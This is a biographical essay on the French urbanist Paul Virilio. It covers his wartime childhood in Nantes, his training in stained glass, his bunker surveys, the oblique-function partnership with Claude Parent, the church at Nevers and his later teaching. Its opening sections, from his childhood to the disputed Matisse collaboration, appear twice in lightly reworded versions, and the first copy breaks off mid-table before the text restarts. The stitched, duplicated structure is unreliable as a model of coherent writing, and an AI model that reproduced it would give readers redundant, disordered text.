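# Paul Virilio: from urbanist and architect to theorist of speed and accident

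## Wartime childhood, stained glass and philosophy lectures, 1932 to 1957

Paul Virilio (1932–2018) was a French urbanist, architect and essayist who argued that speed is a form of power and that every invention brings its own kind of accident. He had no formal training as an architect and came to these subjects through stained glass, army maps and philosophy lectures. In *La mort de Paul Virilio, urbaniste et philosophe*, Droit (2018) gives a common reason for reading him, which is that he was writing about remote work and the digital revolution when almost nobody else was.

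Nearly everything on record about Virilio's youth comes from Virilio himself, much of it from interviews he gave in his sixties and seventies. By then he had long been using his childhood as evidence for his theories, so the dates and distances are worth checking.

### Nantes under occupation

Virilio's mother was Breton and his father was an Italian communist. In 1939, when he was seven, he moved from Paris to Nantes, a port city near the mouth of the Loire. Armitage, in *Beyond Postmodernism?*, calls the move an evacuation. The Germans reached Nantes within a year.

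Virilio gave differing accounts of the Germans' arrival in Nantes. In *The Administration of Fear* (*L'administration de la peur*, 2010), a book-length conversation with Bertrand Richard, he says he heard in the morning that the Germans were at Orléans, and by noon their lorries were in the streets of Nantes. In an earlier interview with the political scientist James Der Derian, reprinted in 16 Beaver Group's *2 More Virilio Interviews* (2004), he puts the gap at ten minutes. *La reconstruction de Nantes* (Archives municipales de Nantes, 2003) dates the German arrival to 19 June 1940. Orléans is some 300 kilometres up the Loire, and an army column could not have covered that distance in a morning on roads full of refugees. Either the news was already old when it reached him, or he remembered two days as one, having been eight at the time.

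Whatever the exact hours, the fall of Nantes taught Virilio how fast war could move. The adults around him remembered the First World War, when armies fought for years over the same ground, but now a city had changed hands before anybody could react. He also linked the invasion to the speed of radio. General de Gaulle had broadcast his appeal from London on 18 June, the day before the Germans reached Nantes, and Virilio saw the lightning war of tanks and the war of the airwaves as beginning together.

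Virilio remembered being confused during the occupation about who the enemy was. His allies were bombing the city, while the German soldiers ate the local biscuits and bought their cold meats where his mother bought hers. The soldiers seemed ordinary until the assassination of the city's German commander, when the occupiers shot hostages and imposed a curfew from four in the afternoon.

The worst of the bombing came in September 1943, when he was eleven. On the 16th the sirens sounded at 15.35, for the 321st time according to the Archives municipales de Nantes. So many earlier alerts had come to nothing that people went to the shelters late or stayed where they were. The American Air Museum's *VIII Bomber Command 97* lists 147 B-17 bombers sent against the port and the German airfield at Château-Bougon, of which 79 bombed the port area and 51 the airfield. Bombs also hit the crowded city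 centre and the main hospital. Two more raids followed on the 23rd, in the morning and evening. The raids on those two days killed 1,463 people, injured 2,500 and destroyed 700 buildings outright.

Virilio told Dumoucel in *Paul Virilio*, an interview for *Vice*, that his father made the family lie in open fields instead of sheltering in cellars, because they had heard people screaming underground as burst pipes drowned them. His recollection fits well with the account of the city's archivists, who describe broken water mains on 16 September and others that the authorities shut off to avoid flooding cellars where people were trapped.

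Elsewhere he exaggerated the destruction. "One single bombardment and all is razed," he told Der Derian, but there were three raids over two days in that month alone, and about 2,000 damaged buildings could be repaired. *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, an obituary in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, goes further, saying the whole city disappeared under "liberation" bombings, though the deadliest raids came eleven months before the Americans entered Nantes. But Virilio was describing how the raids changed a child's idea of a city. He explained that a boy thinks a city is as permanent as a mountain range, and then sees it wrecked in an afternoon.

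"War was my university," Virilio told Der Derian, and Droit likewise treats the bombing as the founding trauma behind his later themes. But in another interview, quoted in the blog post *fortress europe* (2007), Virilio said that as a boy he "did not really internalise" the significance of the war. The two statements are in slight tension, but both can be true if he learned the lesson later. He said roughly this in 2010, when he described a "retrospective" perception of a falsified world in which a child could no longer trust adults. Virilio therefore formed his theory as an adult and then found that it fit his childhood, rather than starting to think about speed at eleven.

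Around 1943 and 1944 he lived in Vertou, a village near Nantes, when much of the city's population had fled to the countryside. He said that he met members of the Resistance there and drew the anti-tank defences south of Nantes for them in a school exercise book, but his own account is the only evidence for this. The coast, an hour away, was closed to civilians, and he first saw the sea after the Liberation, along with the German bunkers he would later photograph.

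### Conversion and the glassmaker's trade

Virilio converted to Christianity in 1950, at eighteen. He explained why in a November 1997 conversation, published as *From Modernism to Hypermodernism and Beyond* (Armitage, 1999). He said he had seen terrible things in the war, which had "just ended", although by 1950 it had been over for five years. He converted in the company of worker-priests, Catholic clergy who took factory jobs and lived among the workers without displaying a cross. The absence of costume and ceremony appealed to him. Rome halted the worker-priest experiment in 1954.

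Virilio respected his father, an Italian communist, but rejected communism, and he said openly that the two were connected. Growing up as his father's son in occupied France had taught him what totalitarian rule was, and he would not join anything that resembled it. He thought his Marxist friends had blocked the war out of their minds. He still placed himself on the left, and called himself an "anarcho-Christian". His books contain little theology because, he said, he had no gift for writing about his faith. He expressed it instead through practical work, including his later work on housing.

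The Church was also an important customer for the trade he was learning. He trained as a master glassmaker at the École des Métiers d'Art, a school of applied arts in Paris. A stained-glass maker draws the window at full size and cuts a paper pattern for each piece. The maker cuts the coloured glass to those patterns, adds faces, folds and shadows in a dark metallic paint, and fires the glass in a kiln until the paint fuses with the surface. Grooved strips of lead hold the pieces together, with solder at the joints and putty to keep out the rain. Some post-war workshops dropped the lead and set thick slabs of glass directly in concrete.

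It was a good moment to enter the craft. *Chagall, Soulages, Benzaken*, the Cité de l'architecture's text on an exhibition of modern stained glass, describes a generation of artists called on to replace windows damaged in the war. Often one person designed a window and another made it. The painter Georges Rouault designed five windows for the church at Assy in the French Alps, and the glassmaker Paul Bony made them in 1947 (Voir et Dire, *Le vitrail contemporain*, 2016).

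That division of labour bears on the best-known claim about Virilio's early career, that he worked with Henri Matisse and Georges Braque. To Armitage he said only that he had painted, and had worked with both men when he was young. His biographers supply places, and they disagree:

| Account | What Virilio did with Matisse |
|---|---|
| Armitage | Worked alongside him as a stained-glass artist in various Paris churches |
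| The European Graduate School | Worked with him on windows in several Paris churches |
| Palais de Tokyo | Collaborated with him at Saint-Paul-de-Vence |
| Semiotext(e) | Studied painting under him |

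## Wartime childhood, stained glass and philosophy lectures, 1932 to 1957

Paul Virilio (1932–2018) was a French urbanist, architect and essayist who argued that speed is a form of power and that every invention brings its own kind of accident. He came to these subjects through stained glass, army maps and philosophy lectures, and had no formal training as an architect. A common reason for reading him, given by Droit (2018) in *La mort de Paul Virilio, urbaniste et philosophe*, is that he was writing about remote work and the digital revolution when almost nobody else was.

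Nearly everything on record about Virilio's youth comes from his own accounts, many of them in interviews he gave in his sixties and seventies. By then he had long been using his childhood as evidence for his theories, so the dates and distances are worth checking.

### Nantes under occupation

Virilio's mother was Breton and his father an Italian communist. In 1939, when he was seven, he moved from Paris to Nantes, a port city near the mouth of the Loire. Armitage, in *Beyond Postmodernism?*, calls the move an evacuation. The Germans arrived in Nantes within a year.

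Virilio told the story of the Germans' arrival in Nantes more than once. In *The Administration of Fear* (*L'administration de la peur*, 2010), a book-length conversation with Bertrand Richard, he says that word came in the morning that the Germans were at Orléans, and that by noon their lorries were driving through Nantes. In an earlier interview with the political scientist James Der Derian, reprinted in 16 Beaver Group's *2 More Virilio Interviews* (2004), he puts the gap at ten minutes. *La reconstruction de Nantes* (2003), by the Archives municipales de Nantes, dates the German arrival to 19 June 1940. Orléans is some 300 kilometres up the Loire, and no army column could cover that distance in a morning on roads full of refugees. Either the news was already old when it reached Virilio, who was eight, or he later remembered the events of two days as one.

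Whatever the exact timing, Virilio learned from the fall of Nantes how fast war had become. The adults around him remembered the First World War, in which armies had spent years fighting over the same ground, but Nantes was taken before anybody could react. He connected this speed with that of radio. General de Gaulle had broadcast his appeal from London on 18 June 1940, the day before the Germans reached Nantes, and Virilio thought the lightning war of tanks and the war of the airwaves belonged together.

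Virilio remembered being confused during the occupation about who the enemy was. His allies were dropping bombs on him, while German soldiers ate the local biscuits and bought their cold meats where his mother bought hers. The soldiers seemed ordinary until the city's German commander was assassinated, when the occupiers shot hostages and imposed a curfew from four in the afternoon.

The worst of the bombing came in September 1943, when he was eleven. On the 16th the sirens sounded at 15.35, for the 321st time by the count of the Archives municipales de Nantes. So many earlier alerts had come to nothing that people went to the shelters late or stayed where they were. The American Air Museum's *VIII Bomber Command 97* lists 147 B-17 bombers in a force sent against the port and the German airfield at Château-Bougon; 79 bombed the port area and 51 the airfield. Bombs also hit the crowded city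 centre and the main hospital. Two more raids followed on the morning and evening of the 23rd. The raids on those two days killed 1,463 people and injured 2,500, and the year's raids destroyed 700 buildings outright.

One of his grimmer recollections is consistent with this record. He told Dumoucel, in *Paul Virilio*, an interview for *Vice*, that his father refused to take the family into cellars and made them lie in open fields instead, because they had heard people screaming underground as burst pipes drowned them. The city's archivists describe water mains that were broken on 16 September, and others that the authorities shut off to avoid flooding cellars where people were trapped.

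Elsewhere he exaggerated the destruction. He told Der Derian, "One single bombardment and all is razed," though there were three raids in that month alone, and some 2,000 damaged buildings could be repaired. *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, an obituary in *Radical Philosophy*, goes further and claims that the whole city disappeared under "liberation" bombings, but the deadliest raids came eleven months before the Americans entered Nantes. But Virilio was describing how the raids changed a child's idea of a city. He explained that a boy thinks a city is as permanent as a mountain range, and then sees it wrecked in an afternoon.

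"War was my university," Virilio told Der Derian, and Droit likewise treats the bombing as the founding trauma behind the later themes. In slight contrast, the blog post *fortress europe* (2007) quotes another interview in which Virilio said that as a boy he "did not really internalise" the significance of the war. The two statements are compatible if he learned the lesson later, which is roughly how he described it in 2010, when he spoke of his "retrospective" perception of a falsified world in which a child could no longer trust adults. As an adult, he found that those years suited a theory he already had; he was not yet thinking about speed at eleven.

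Around 1943 and 1944, when many people were leaving Nantes for the countryside, he lived in the nearby village of Vertou. He said he met members of the Resistance there and drew the anti-tank defences south of Nantes for them in a school exercise book, but his own account is the only evidence for this. The coast was an hour away but was a forbidden zone, so he first saw the sea, and the German bunkers he would later photograph, after the Liberation.

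### Conversion and the glassmaker's trade

Virilio converted to Christianity in 1950, at eighteen. He explained why in a November 1997 conversation that Armitage (1999) published as *From Modernism to Hypermodernism and Beyond*. He said he had seen terrible things in the war, which he described as having "just ended", though it had ended five years before his conversion. He converted in the company of worker-priests, Catholic clergy who took factory jobs and lived among the workers without displaying a cross. Their lack of costume and show appealed to him. Rome halted the worker-priest experiment in 1954.

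Virilio respected his father, an Italian communist, but rejected communism, and he said openly that this was partly a son's reaction. He also thought that many of his contemporaries had blocked out the war, whereas he had learned what totalitarian rule was as a communist's son in occupied France and would not join anything that resembled it. He still placed himself on the left and called himself an "anarcho-Christian". His books contain little theology; he said he had no gift for writing about his faith. He expressed it instead through practical work, including his later work on housing.

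The Church was also an important customer for the trade he was learning. He trained as a master glassmaker at the École des Métiers d'Art, a school of applied arts in Paris. A stained-glass maker draws the window at full size and cuts a paper pattern for each piece. The maker then cuts the coloured glass to those patterns, adds faces, folds and shadows in a dark metallic paint, and fires the glass in a kiln until the paint fuses with the surface. Grooved strips of lead hold the pieces together, soldered at the joints and sealed with putty to keep out the rain. Some post-war workshops dropped the lead and set thick slabs of glass directly in concrete.

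It was a good moment to enter the craft. Cité de l'architecture's *Chagall, Soulages, Benzaken*, a text on an exhibition of modern stained glass, describes how a generation of artists replaced windows damaged in the war. Often one person designed a window and another made it. Voir et Dire's *Le vitrail contemporain* (2016) records that the painter Georges Rouault designed five windows for the church at Assy in the French Alps, and that the glassmaker Paul Bony made them in 1947.

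That division of labour bears on the best-known claim about Virilio's early career, that he worked with Henri Matisse and Georges Braque. Virilio told Armitage only that he had painted, and had worked with both men when he was young. Biographical accounts disagree about where. Armitage and The European Graduate School's staff profile, *Paul Virilio*, place his work with Matisse in various Paris churches. *Paul Virilio (Paris, 1932--)* and Palais de Tokyo's *Paul Virilio* both place the work with Matisse at Saint-Paul-de-Vence, near Nice, and the work with Braque at Varengeville, on the Norman coast. *The Accident of Art*, from his American publisher Semiotext(e), states instead that he trained as a painter and studied under both men.

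The Vence area is the more likely location for Virilio's work on Matisse's windows. Matisse designed the windows of the Chapel of the Rosary in Vence, the town next to Saint-Paul, whereas no Paris church is known for windows by him. The staff profile is also unreliable about Virilio's education, since it lists him as studying architecture at the Sorbonne, which did not teach it. The two versions may both be right, because Bony, who made Rouault's windows for Assy and Matisse's for Vence, had his workshop in Paris, and a trainee could have worked on Matisse's glass there without going south. This is a guess, since none of these accounts names a workshop or a window. Virilio was nineteen when the chapel opened in 1951 and twenty-two when Matisse died, so he was more probably a junior assistant than a collaborator. The connection with Braque is easier to explain, because Braque had a house at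 Varengeville and designed windows there in the 1950s.

### Phenomenology, Gestalt psychology and the Sorbonne

Virilio traced his intellectual origins to two schools of thought about perception. One was phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that starts from how a perceiving, embodied person experiences things. Maurice Merleau-Ponty, its leading French exponent after the war, gives the example of a blind man's stick in *Phenomenology of Perception* (*Phénoménologie de la perception*, 1945). At first the man feels the stick pressing on his palm. With practice he stops noticing the pressure and feels the kerb at the tip, as if his body reached that far. Measuring the stick would never reveal this change, so a phenomenologist starts from the man's experience of walking with it.

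Gestalt psychology, the school centred on Berlin, holds that we perceive organised wholes before separate parts. Max Wertheimer, one of its founders, published the classic demonstration in 1912. He showed people two lines in slightly different positions, one after the other, and when the interval was around six hundredths of a second they saw a single line move, though neither line had moved. The motion belonged to the sequence as a whole rather than to either line. It also depended entirely on timing, so it is easy to see why the idea would appeal to Virilio, who later wrote about speed and cinema.

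When Armitage asked what he had learned most from Merleau-Ponty, Virilio explained why *Phenomenology of Perception* had attracted him but named no particular doctrine. He called himself "a man of the gaze", absorbed in perception since childhood and through painting, and placed himself where the book meets the psychology of form. He also mentioned reading Einstein and Bergson. He seems to have taken a starting point from Merleau-Ponty, the habit of asking how a building or a machine affects the person who perceives it.

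How he came by this philosophy is less clear than most short biographies suggest. He could not have studied phenomenology under Merleau-Ponty at the Sorbonne after serving in the Algerian War, although Armitage says he did and Lapham's Quarterly's *Paul Virilio* repeats it. Merleau-Ponty taught at the Sorbonne from 1949 to 1952, then at the Collège de France until his death in 1961. The Algerian War did not begin until November 1954.

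Virilio did not put the events in that order when he spoke to Armitage. He called himself a pupil of Merleau-Ponty, Jean Wahl and Vladimir Jankélévitch, who were "teaching at the Sorbonne at that time", but gave no year. Droit and the Palais de Tokyo list Jankélévitch and the sociologist Raymond Aron, but not Merleau-Ponty, and both say that Virilio followed these courses while training in glass.

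If that overlap is right, the simplest explanation is that Virilio heard Merleau-Ponty earlier, before he went to Algeria. He could have sat in on lectures at the Sorbonne as an art student, between the ages of seventeen and twenty. Alternatively, he may have heard him after the war at the Collège de France, across the street, where lectures are open to anyone, and people later confused the two institutions. The first explanation requires fewer errors in the accounts. Aron complicates it slightly because he took up his Sorbonne chair only in 1955, so if Virilio heard him there, he must have kept attending lectures for some years or returned to them. Jankélévitch is the only name on both lists. None of these accounts mentions enrolment or a degree, and "pupil" may mean no more than a regular listener. The influence would be no less real, but "studied under Merleau-Ponty" is a stronger description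 than the evidence supports.

### Freiburg and the Aurès

Virilio spent about eighteen months of his military service in Germany and six in Algeria. He was an artillery gunner stationed at Freiburg, at the headquarters of the First French Army in the French occupation zone. There he made maps on Marshal Juin's staff, surveying the Black Forest for manoeuvres. The English text of his interview with Armitage calls him a "cartographic officer", but the term is probably loose, since Lapham's Quarterly says he reached the rank of sergeant.

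Artillery crews often fire at targets they cannot see, so they rely on maps. Virilio emphasized such links between war and perception. He told Armitage that military space is "an organized form of perception", and in a few sentences he moved from Gestalt theory to the Black Forest surveys to a coastline that an army had arranged so that it could control it by sight. The map-making bears more directly on what he did next than any other episode of his youth, because it taught him to read a landscape as a soldier would.

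Virilio's six months in the Aurès mountains of eastern Algeria feature much less in his account of himself. When Armitage asked how he had come to think about military space, he talked at length about Germany and did not mention Algeria.

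## The bunker surveys and the church at Nevers, 1957 to 1968

In the late 1950s Virilio began to study the coast that the Germans had closed to him as a boy. He had first reached it in the summer of 1945. In *Silence and the Scream*, LaHood (2013) quotes his memory of the great beach at La Baule, near the mouth of the Loire, with fewer than a dozen people on the sand and no vehicles in the streets. According to *Paul Virilio y el búnker* (Atanasio Guisado, Molina Rozalem and Arévalo Rodríguez, 2021), bomb experts were still combing the beaches for mines that summer. Until then people in Nantes had known the Atlantic Wall, the German coastal defences, only from cinema newsreels. Virilio told Armitage that the bunkers struck him like the statues on Easter Island.

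### Walking the Atlantic Wall

He took up the subject about thirteen years later, during a beach holiday at Saint-Guénolé in the far west of Brittany. The preface to his book on the bunkers dates the survey from 1958 to 1965, but he told Armitage that he took the first photographs in 1957. Perhaps he took some pictures before he thought of them as a survey.

Virilio worked mostly on foot, following the high-tide line between Brest and Concarneau and sketching and photographing the bunkers as he went. This stretch of western Brittany was a small part of a system that ran as far as Denmark and, by his count, had 15,000 bunkers. (Armitage had suggested 1,500, and Virilio corrected him.) He also used archives, and from 1960 he spent five years on a manifesto called "Architecture cryptique", for which he went to Germany several times and studied the air-raid shelters of the big cities and the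 older border fortifications of the Maginot and Siegfried lines.

Virilio still earned his living from stained glass. LaHood dates his arrival at Paul Bony's Paris studio to 1952, so Bony was probably his link to Matisse, though Matisse's chapel at Vence had already opened in 1951. Virilio met Le Corbusier through the studio, and thought the architect's rough concrete was closely related to that of the bunkers. He dated the meeting to 1958 and said that Le Corbusier was then working on his chapel at Ronchamp, but that chapel opened in 1955. Either they met earlier, or they talked about the monastery of La Tourette, which was under construction in 1958.

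The bunkers had rounded corners, very thick walls and narrow slits for openings. Virilio compared them to turtle shells and abandoned helmets, hard outer layers for soft bodies. They also reminded him of tombs, and Hidden Architecture, an architecture website, mentions that he compared them to Egyptian mastabas and Etruscan burial chambers. He made much of this likeness, which is odd for a building meant to keep people alive. He said in an interview that concrete "offers life through its protection", but in the book he describes a visitor who grows slow and heavy inside a bunker, as if already stiffening into a corpse.

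He also wanted to know why the bunkers stood where they did, facing an empty ocean beside the seaside villas. The slit in a bunker's wall determines what the men inside can see and therefore hit. With enough bunkers along a shore, an army can watch every stretch of sand. This can't be seen from any single bunker, but Virilio, who was drawn to Gestalt psychology, looked at them as a whole and concluded that the Germans had organised thousands of kilometres of coast so that they could control it by sight. He told Armitage that this taught him how total the war had been, because besides killing people it had rearranged the land, as the Great Wall had done in China.

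The wall was also out of date almost as soon as it was finished, because bombers could fly over it. Virilio placed the bunkers at the end of a long history of frontier works beginning with the Roman limes, and wrote that they had run aground at "the precise moment of the sky's arrival in war". His own experience of living under the bombers gave him good reason to notice this.

This adds little as an account of German planning, since the Organisation Todt, the engineering body that Celeste Olalquiaga names as the builder, presumably knew why it put each gun where it did. Looking at the bunkers as architecture was new. By Virilio's account, people living beside them hardly noticed them.

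Virilio published a first, short version of "Bunker Archaeology" in 1966, in the journal he ran with the architect Claude Parent. LaHood and Celeste Olalquiaga both give that date, but Atanasio Guisado and colleagues date this printing to 1967 and the text itself to 1958. The book *Bunker Archaeology* (*Bunker archéologie*) followed in 1975, with an exhibition of the same name at the Musée des Arts Décoratifs in Paris. The Centre de Création Industrielle organised the exhibition and Virilio curated it. Maguolo, in *Decriptare il bunker*, says it ran from December 1975 to February 1976. Reviewing it for the Spanish magazine *Triunfo*, Antonio Bonet Correa called the bunkers the last examples of military architecture on the surface; the nuclear threat drove later defences underground.

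An English edition did not appear until 1994, the fiftieth anniversary of the Normandy landings. Artists still took an interest, and Virilio recalled that the American sculptor Robert Morris was among those who came to discuss the book with him. Atanasio Guisado and colleagues regard him as the pioneer in treating twentieth-century fortifications as heritage, though of an "inconvenient" kind that both attracts and repels people. Celeste Olalquiaga finds most of the concerns of his later books already present in this one. This is less surprising given that the full book came out only two years before *Speed and Politics* (*Vitesse et politique*, 1977), and he may not have worked out all of these ideas when he was on the beach in 1958.

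### Claude Parent and the journal

Parent (1923–2016) was nine years older than Virilio and already had a practice. Parent (2011), in *Klinik oder Kino Oder Kirche*, writes that they met through a mutual friend, the painter Michel Carrade, and shared nothing in character or profession except a passion for architecture. LaHood gives a different account, in which Virilio was looking for a flat in Paris and two years later bought one that Parent had designed. The two accounts are compatible if Carrade introduced them.

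Parent supplied the technical knowledge and a taste for buildings that look about to fall over. He had belonged to Groupe Espace, a circle of architects, painters and sculptors that included André Bloc, the editor of *L'Architecture d'Aujourd'hui*. Parent's Villa Drusch at Versailles is a cube tipped onto a slant, and Virilio saw a resemblance between such houses and the bunkers. Virilio introduced Parent to the bunkers. Parent found his enthusiasm infectious and came to admire their size, the continuity of their forms and the way they related to the landscape.

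In 1963 Virilio and Claude Parent founded Architecture Principe with Carrade and the sculptor Morice Lipsi. When the architectural press took little notice of their ideas, they started a journal of the same name. Frac Centre's *Architecture Principe (Claude Parent, Paul Virilio)* and L'Architecture d'Aujourd'hui (2016) both date its nine issues from February to December 1966.

In the journal, Parent and Virilio complained that cities were failing to cope with their growing populations. They blamed this partly on right-angled space, which they called a "micro-ghetto" where people lived in stacked boxes, each behind a vertical wall. They wanted to replace both the horizontal and the vertical with the slope at every scale. One issue dealt with a "third urban order", another with great inclined structures that would stretch above protected land, and the last with a plan for the town of Charleville.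 Their emblem was two crossed slanting lines, which make a multiplication sign instead of the plus sign formed by a horizontal and a vertical. The slope was supposed to multiply the usable space, though Virilio admitted that this often made people smile.

They also quarrelled with Le Corbusier about the body. His Modulor was a scale of proportions based on a standing man, and Virilio thought it bourgeois. He preferred Nietzsche's dancer, a body in motion and never quite in balance. Much later he called the idea of living on ramps "an unconscious reaction to the deportation to concentration camps". Nobody can check an unconscious motive, and this one resembles the links to the war that he made throughout his later interviews. The journal's 1966 argument was about crowded cities and lazy bodies, and it should be judged on those grounds.

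### Living on a slope

The oblique function was Parent and Virilio's proposal that people should live and move on sloping floors instead of horizontal ones. They designed at least one private house on this principle, the Mariotti house at Saint-Germain-en-Laye, west of Paris, though LaHood says it was never built.

If the living room of such a house is six metres long and its floor rises one metre in every ten, the far end is 60 centimetres higher than the near end. A person weighing 70 kilograms has to push against about a tenth of that weight, or seven kilograms, when walking up the room, and the same force pushes them forward on the way down. Walking up is slower than walking down, and even standing still takes a little attention.

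Ordinary furniture works badly on a sloping floor. A table 1.5 metres long sits 15 centimetres lower at one end, a chair leans, and anything on wheels rolls away. The owner can cut the legs to fit one spot, but the furniture then has to stay there. Alternatively, the architect can build seats, beds and tables into the floor.

Sloping floors change circulation most. In a conventional house, people live in rooms and move between them through corridors and stairs, which have no other use. On a slope, the living room can itself lead to the next storey, which is what Parent and Virilio meant by "habitable circulation". The inclined plane also divides the space without closing it off, since its top can serve as a floor and its underside as a ceiling. The slope multiplies usable surface, apparently in the sense that people can stand on it but not on a vertical wall.

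At a slope of one in ten, however, a ramp needs 25 metres to climb a storey of two and a half metres, so the house becomes very long or the ramp has to double back. At one in three it needs only seven and a half metres, but the walker has to push against nearly a third of his weight. The angle determines whether the house is pleasant or exhausting to walk through, and Virilio himself spoke of "very slight" slopes.

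Parent and Virilio wanted people to exert themselves. According to Frac Centre, they reasoned that a person who has to make an effort on a ramp takes an active part in the architecture, and that the easier flow of movement between people ought to deepen their relationships. The first claim is fairly convincing, because anyone who has walked on a steep deck knows how much more the body notices, but nobody had evidence for the second. A dancer was also a convenient choice of model, since a slope that stimulates a dancer may discourage an old woman with a stick from leaving her chair.

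### Sainte-Bernadette du Banlay

The slopes had begun with a church at Banlay, a northern suburb of Nevers. Monseigneur Vial and the parish priest, Abbé Bourgoin, launched a competition for the building in 1963 (Brault, Joly and Barnoud, *Sainte-Bernardette du Banlay, Nevers*, 2009). It was to honour Bernadette Soubirous, who as a girl reported visions of the Virgin Mary in a grotto at Lourdes and spent her last years in a convent at Nevers.

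Parent and Virilio each made their first sketches alone. Parent recalls that these already had the sloping planes of the finished church and a plan with the width of a traditional church but not its length. The two then worked side by side and asked what would happen if everybody lived on sloping floors. Parent wanted twenty-four hours to think it over, because he expected everyone, including other architects, to think them mad. He agreed, and the theory took up every spare moment from then on. Bourgoin, who was young and sympathetic, helped them win over the church authorities.

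The architects split a hexagonal plan in two, offset the halves, and raised a concrete shell over each so that the two interlock. Stairs lead up into the building through the gaps between them, and a band of daylight runs overhead along the break, which Parent called a "fault line". A central pillar carries both halves, which jut out heavily on either side. The room for worship therefore hangs above the ground, a "suspended crypt" in the words of Brault and colleagues, and has a heart-shaped cross-section. Inside, two large sloping planes form the nave and the chancel. The bare concrete and mostly overhead light make the interior feel intimate, whereas the exterior could pass for a boulder or a gun emplacement. Bourgogne Tourisme's *Eglise Sainte Bernadette du Banlay* quotes Parent calling it armour, with a threshold "difficult to cross" and a protective space behind it.

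Virilio explained to Armitage why he had modelled the church on a bunker. Bernadette had her visions in a grotto, and he thought of grottoes and bunkers alike as crypts, or hidden places. In Düsseldorf he had come across wartime air-raid shelters that Protestants and Catholics had turned into churches, and it occurred to him that people go to both shelters and churches to be saved. The threat of atomic war made the subject somewhat urgent, as many people were thinking about fallout shelters. He said he wanted to "Christianize" the bunker. Given his conversion, there is no reason to doubt his sincerity, though parishioners who remembered the occupation might understandably have seen only a bunker.

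Published dates for the church range from 1962 to 1968. Brault and colleagues put the construction in 1964 and 1965, LaHood puts it between 1964 and 1966, and Frac Centre gives 1963 to 1966 for the whole project. Most of the disagreement disappears if some dates are counted from the competition and others from the building work. The exception is 1968, which appears in SOS Brutalism's *Claude Parent / Paul Virilio* and in Tommasini's *Claude Parent*, although a caption in the latter gives 1966. The 1968 date may come from the end of the partnership.

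Many people disliked the church. Atanasio Guisado and colleagues report that it looked too much like the German fortifications along the coast, and that some couples still refuse to marry there. They also quote a condescending British assessment that the group's manifestos were pompous but the church was relatively cosy. The partners' work attracted more interest in Italy and especially in Spain, where the magazine *Nueva Forma* published it almost as soon as it appeared in France.

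The French state eventually gave the church official recognition. Nevers Tourisme's *The Church of Sainte Bernadette of Banlay* dates its listing as a historic monument to 2000, while Atanasio Guisado and colleagues write that the prefecture in Dijon declared it twentieth-century heritage in 2005. These appear to be separate distinctions, and SOS Brutalism gives both years. It also reports that the church leaks and needs renovation. When Virilio died, the Ministère de la Culture called the building a joint masterpiece by him and Parent, but the architect François Roche, in a text printed beside Parent's, treats the church as Parent's, designed with Virilio's "initial complicity".

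Critics also dispute whether the church demonstrates the oblique function. Fullaondo Buigas De Dalmau (2013), in *La iglesia de Sainte-Bernadette en Nevers*, argues that it turns Virilio's old obsession with bunkers into a building and brings Parent's earlier experiments with form to a close, so presenting it as a built version of the theory has confused people about both the church and the theory. Moreno Moreno and Solano Rojo (2019), in *El hormigón críptico de l'Église de Sainte Bernadette du Banlay en Nevers*, likewise weigh the oblique doctrine against the material borrowed from the bunkers.

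The architects themselves conceded much of this. Parent described the design as a meeting of two independent ideas, the oblique structure and the look of the bunker, each taken as far as it would go. When Virilio explained the church to Armitage, he talked about crypts, shelters and salvation, and brought up sloping floors only afterwards, as a separate topic. But Parent remembered the slopes being in the first sketches, before there was a theory for them to illustrate. If he is right, the sloping floors were part of the design from the start, and the theory grew out of the church.

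Fullaondo Buigas De Dalmau is therefore more convincing about the exterior and the broken plan, but goes too far if the argument is that the sloping floors don't matter. Still, the floors are little evidence for the oblique function as a way of life. A congregation sits facing one way for an hour and then leaves, as theatre audiences have done on sloping floors for centuries, and neither use shows that people should cook and sleep on a slope.

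### The break with Parent

Parent and Virilio completed only one other building together, a research centre at Vélizy for the aerospace work of the Thomson-Houston group. They worked on it from 1964 to 1968, and it later became a missile factory. LaHood says they had no idea of this while they were designing it, though given the client, they could probably have imagined it. Virilio said he felt he had built both the church and the gates of hell.

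Virilio and Parent planned to test the oblique function on themselves. They would build a raised, sloping dwelling at the University of Nanterre, called Pendular Destabilizer No. 1, and live in it for several weeks to find out which angles suited which activities. The experiment would have provided evidence that the theory lacked, but the student revolt of May 1968 began at Nanterre, and the structure was never built.

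The revolt also ended the partnership. Virilio threw himself into it, while Parent opposed it. "I went to the left, and he went to the right," Virilio told Armitage. He dismissed Architecture Principe as a typical "youth group", although by then he was thirty-six and Parent forty-five. Parent called the events "idiotic" and said he had no stomach for revolutionary committees or for a partner who now went by "Comrade Paul". He added that Virilio was no fool and had gone home to take a bath on the day the police cleared the occupied Odéon theatre. Both men were speaking in the 1990s and may have polished their stories, but they agree that they quarrelled over politics rather than their architectural ideas.

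Virilio gave up building. Parent went on drawing inclined floors, and Jean Nouvel, who had worked in the studio in the late 1960s, built a house, the Maison Delbigot, on the same principles. In 1996 the former partners published a tenth issue of the journal, thirty years after the ninth.

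## Teaching architecture and writing on speed and war, 1968 to 1998

### May 1968 and the architecture school

The 1968 revolt ended Virilio's partnership with Parent and led him into teaching. He joined the occupations of the Sorbonne and the Odéon theatre, and Paolo Fabbri, who knew him, recalls in *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018* that he went through those weeks with the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Students at the École Spéciale d'Architecture, a private school in Paris, then formally asked him to teach there. He had no degree in architecture, but that may have mattered little in a year when students were challenging professors of every kind.

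Sources conflict on the dates of his posts there. Virilio told Armitage that he joined in 1968, but other accounts say he became a professor in 1969. Both can be right if the students asked for him during the revolt and the school appointed him the next year. He then became director of studies, probably in 1973. Literariness' *Key Theories of Paul Virilio* (2018) lists him as general director from 1975 and chairman of the board from 1989, and dates his retirement to 1998. Some biographers say he became president in 1990, which is presumably the same office as chairman. The biography published by the ZKM, an art centre in Karlsruhe, lists him as chairman and director from 1968 to 1998, but it seems to combine the different jobs he held over those thirty years.

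Virilio taught that an architect's raw material is space, before bricks and concrete, and that space was in a critical condition because electronic communication was starting to replace it. He found support for this in fractals, shapes that are irregular at every scale, which the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot studied. A straight line has one dimension and a flat surface has two, but a curve as ragged as a coastline can have a dimension in between, such as 1.25. Virilio concluded that the unified space of modern architecture had broken up. This inference is weak, because a room still has three dimensions even if a coastline has a fractional one. He credited Mandelbrot and dated his own first inkling of these ideas to the 1960s, but Mandelbrot coined the word "fractal" only in 1975. As with his childhood, Virilio seems to have read a later idea back into earlier years.

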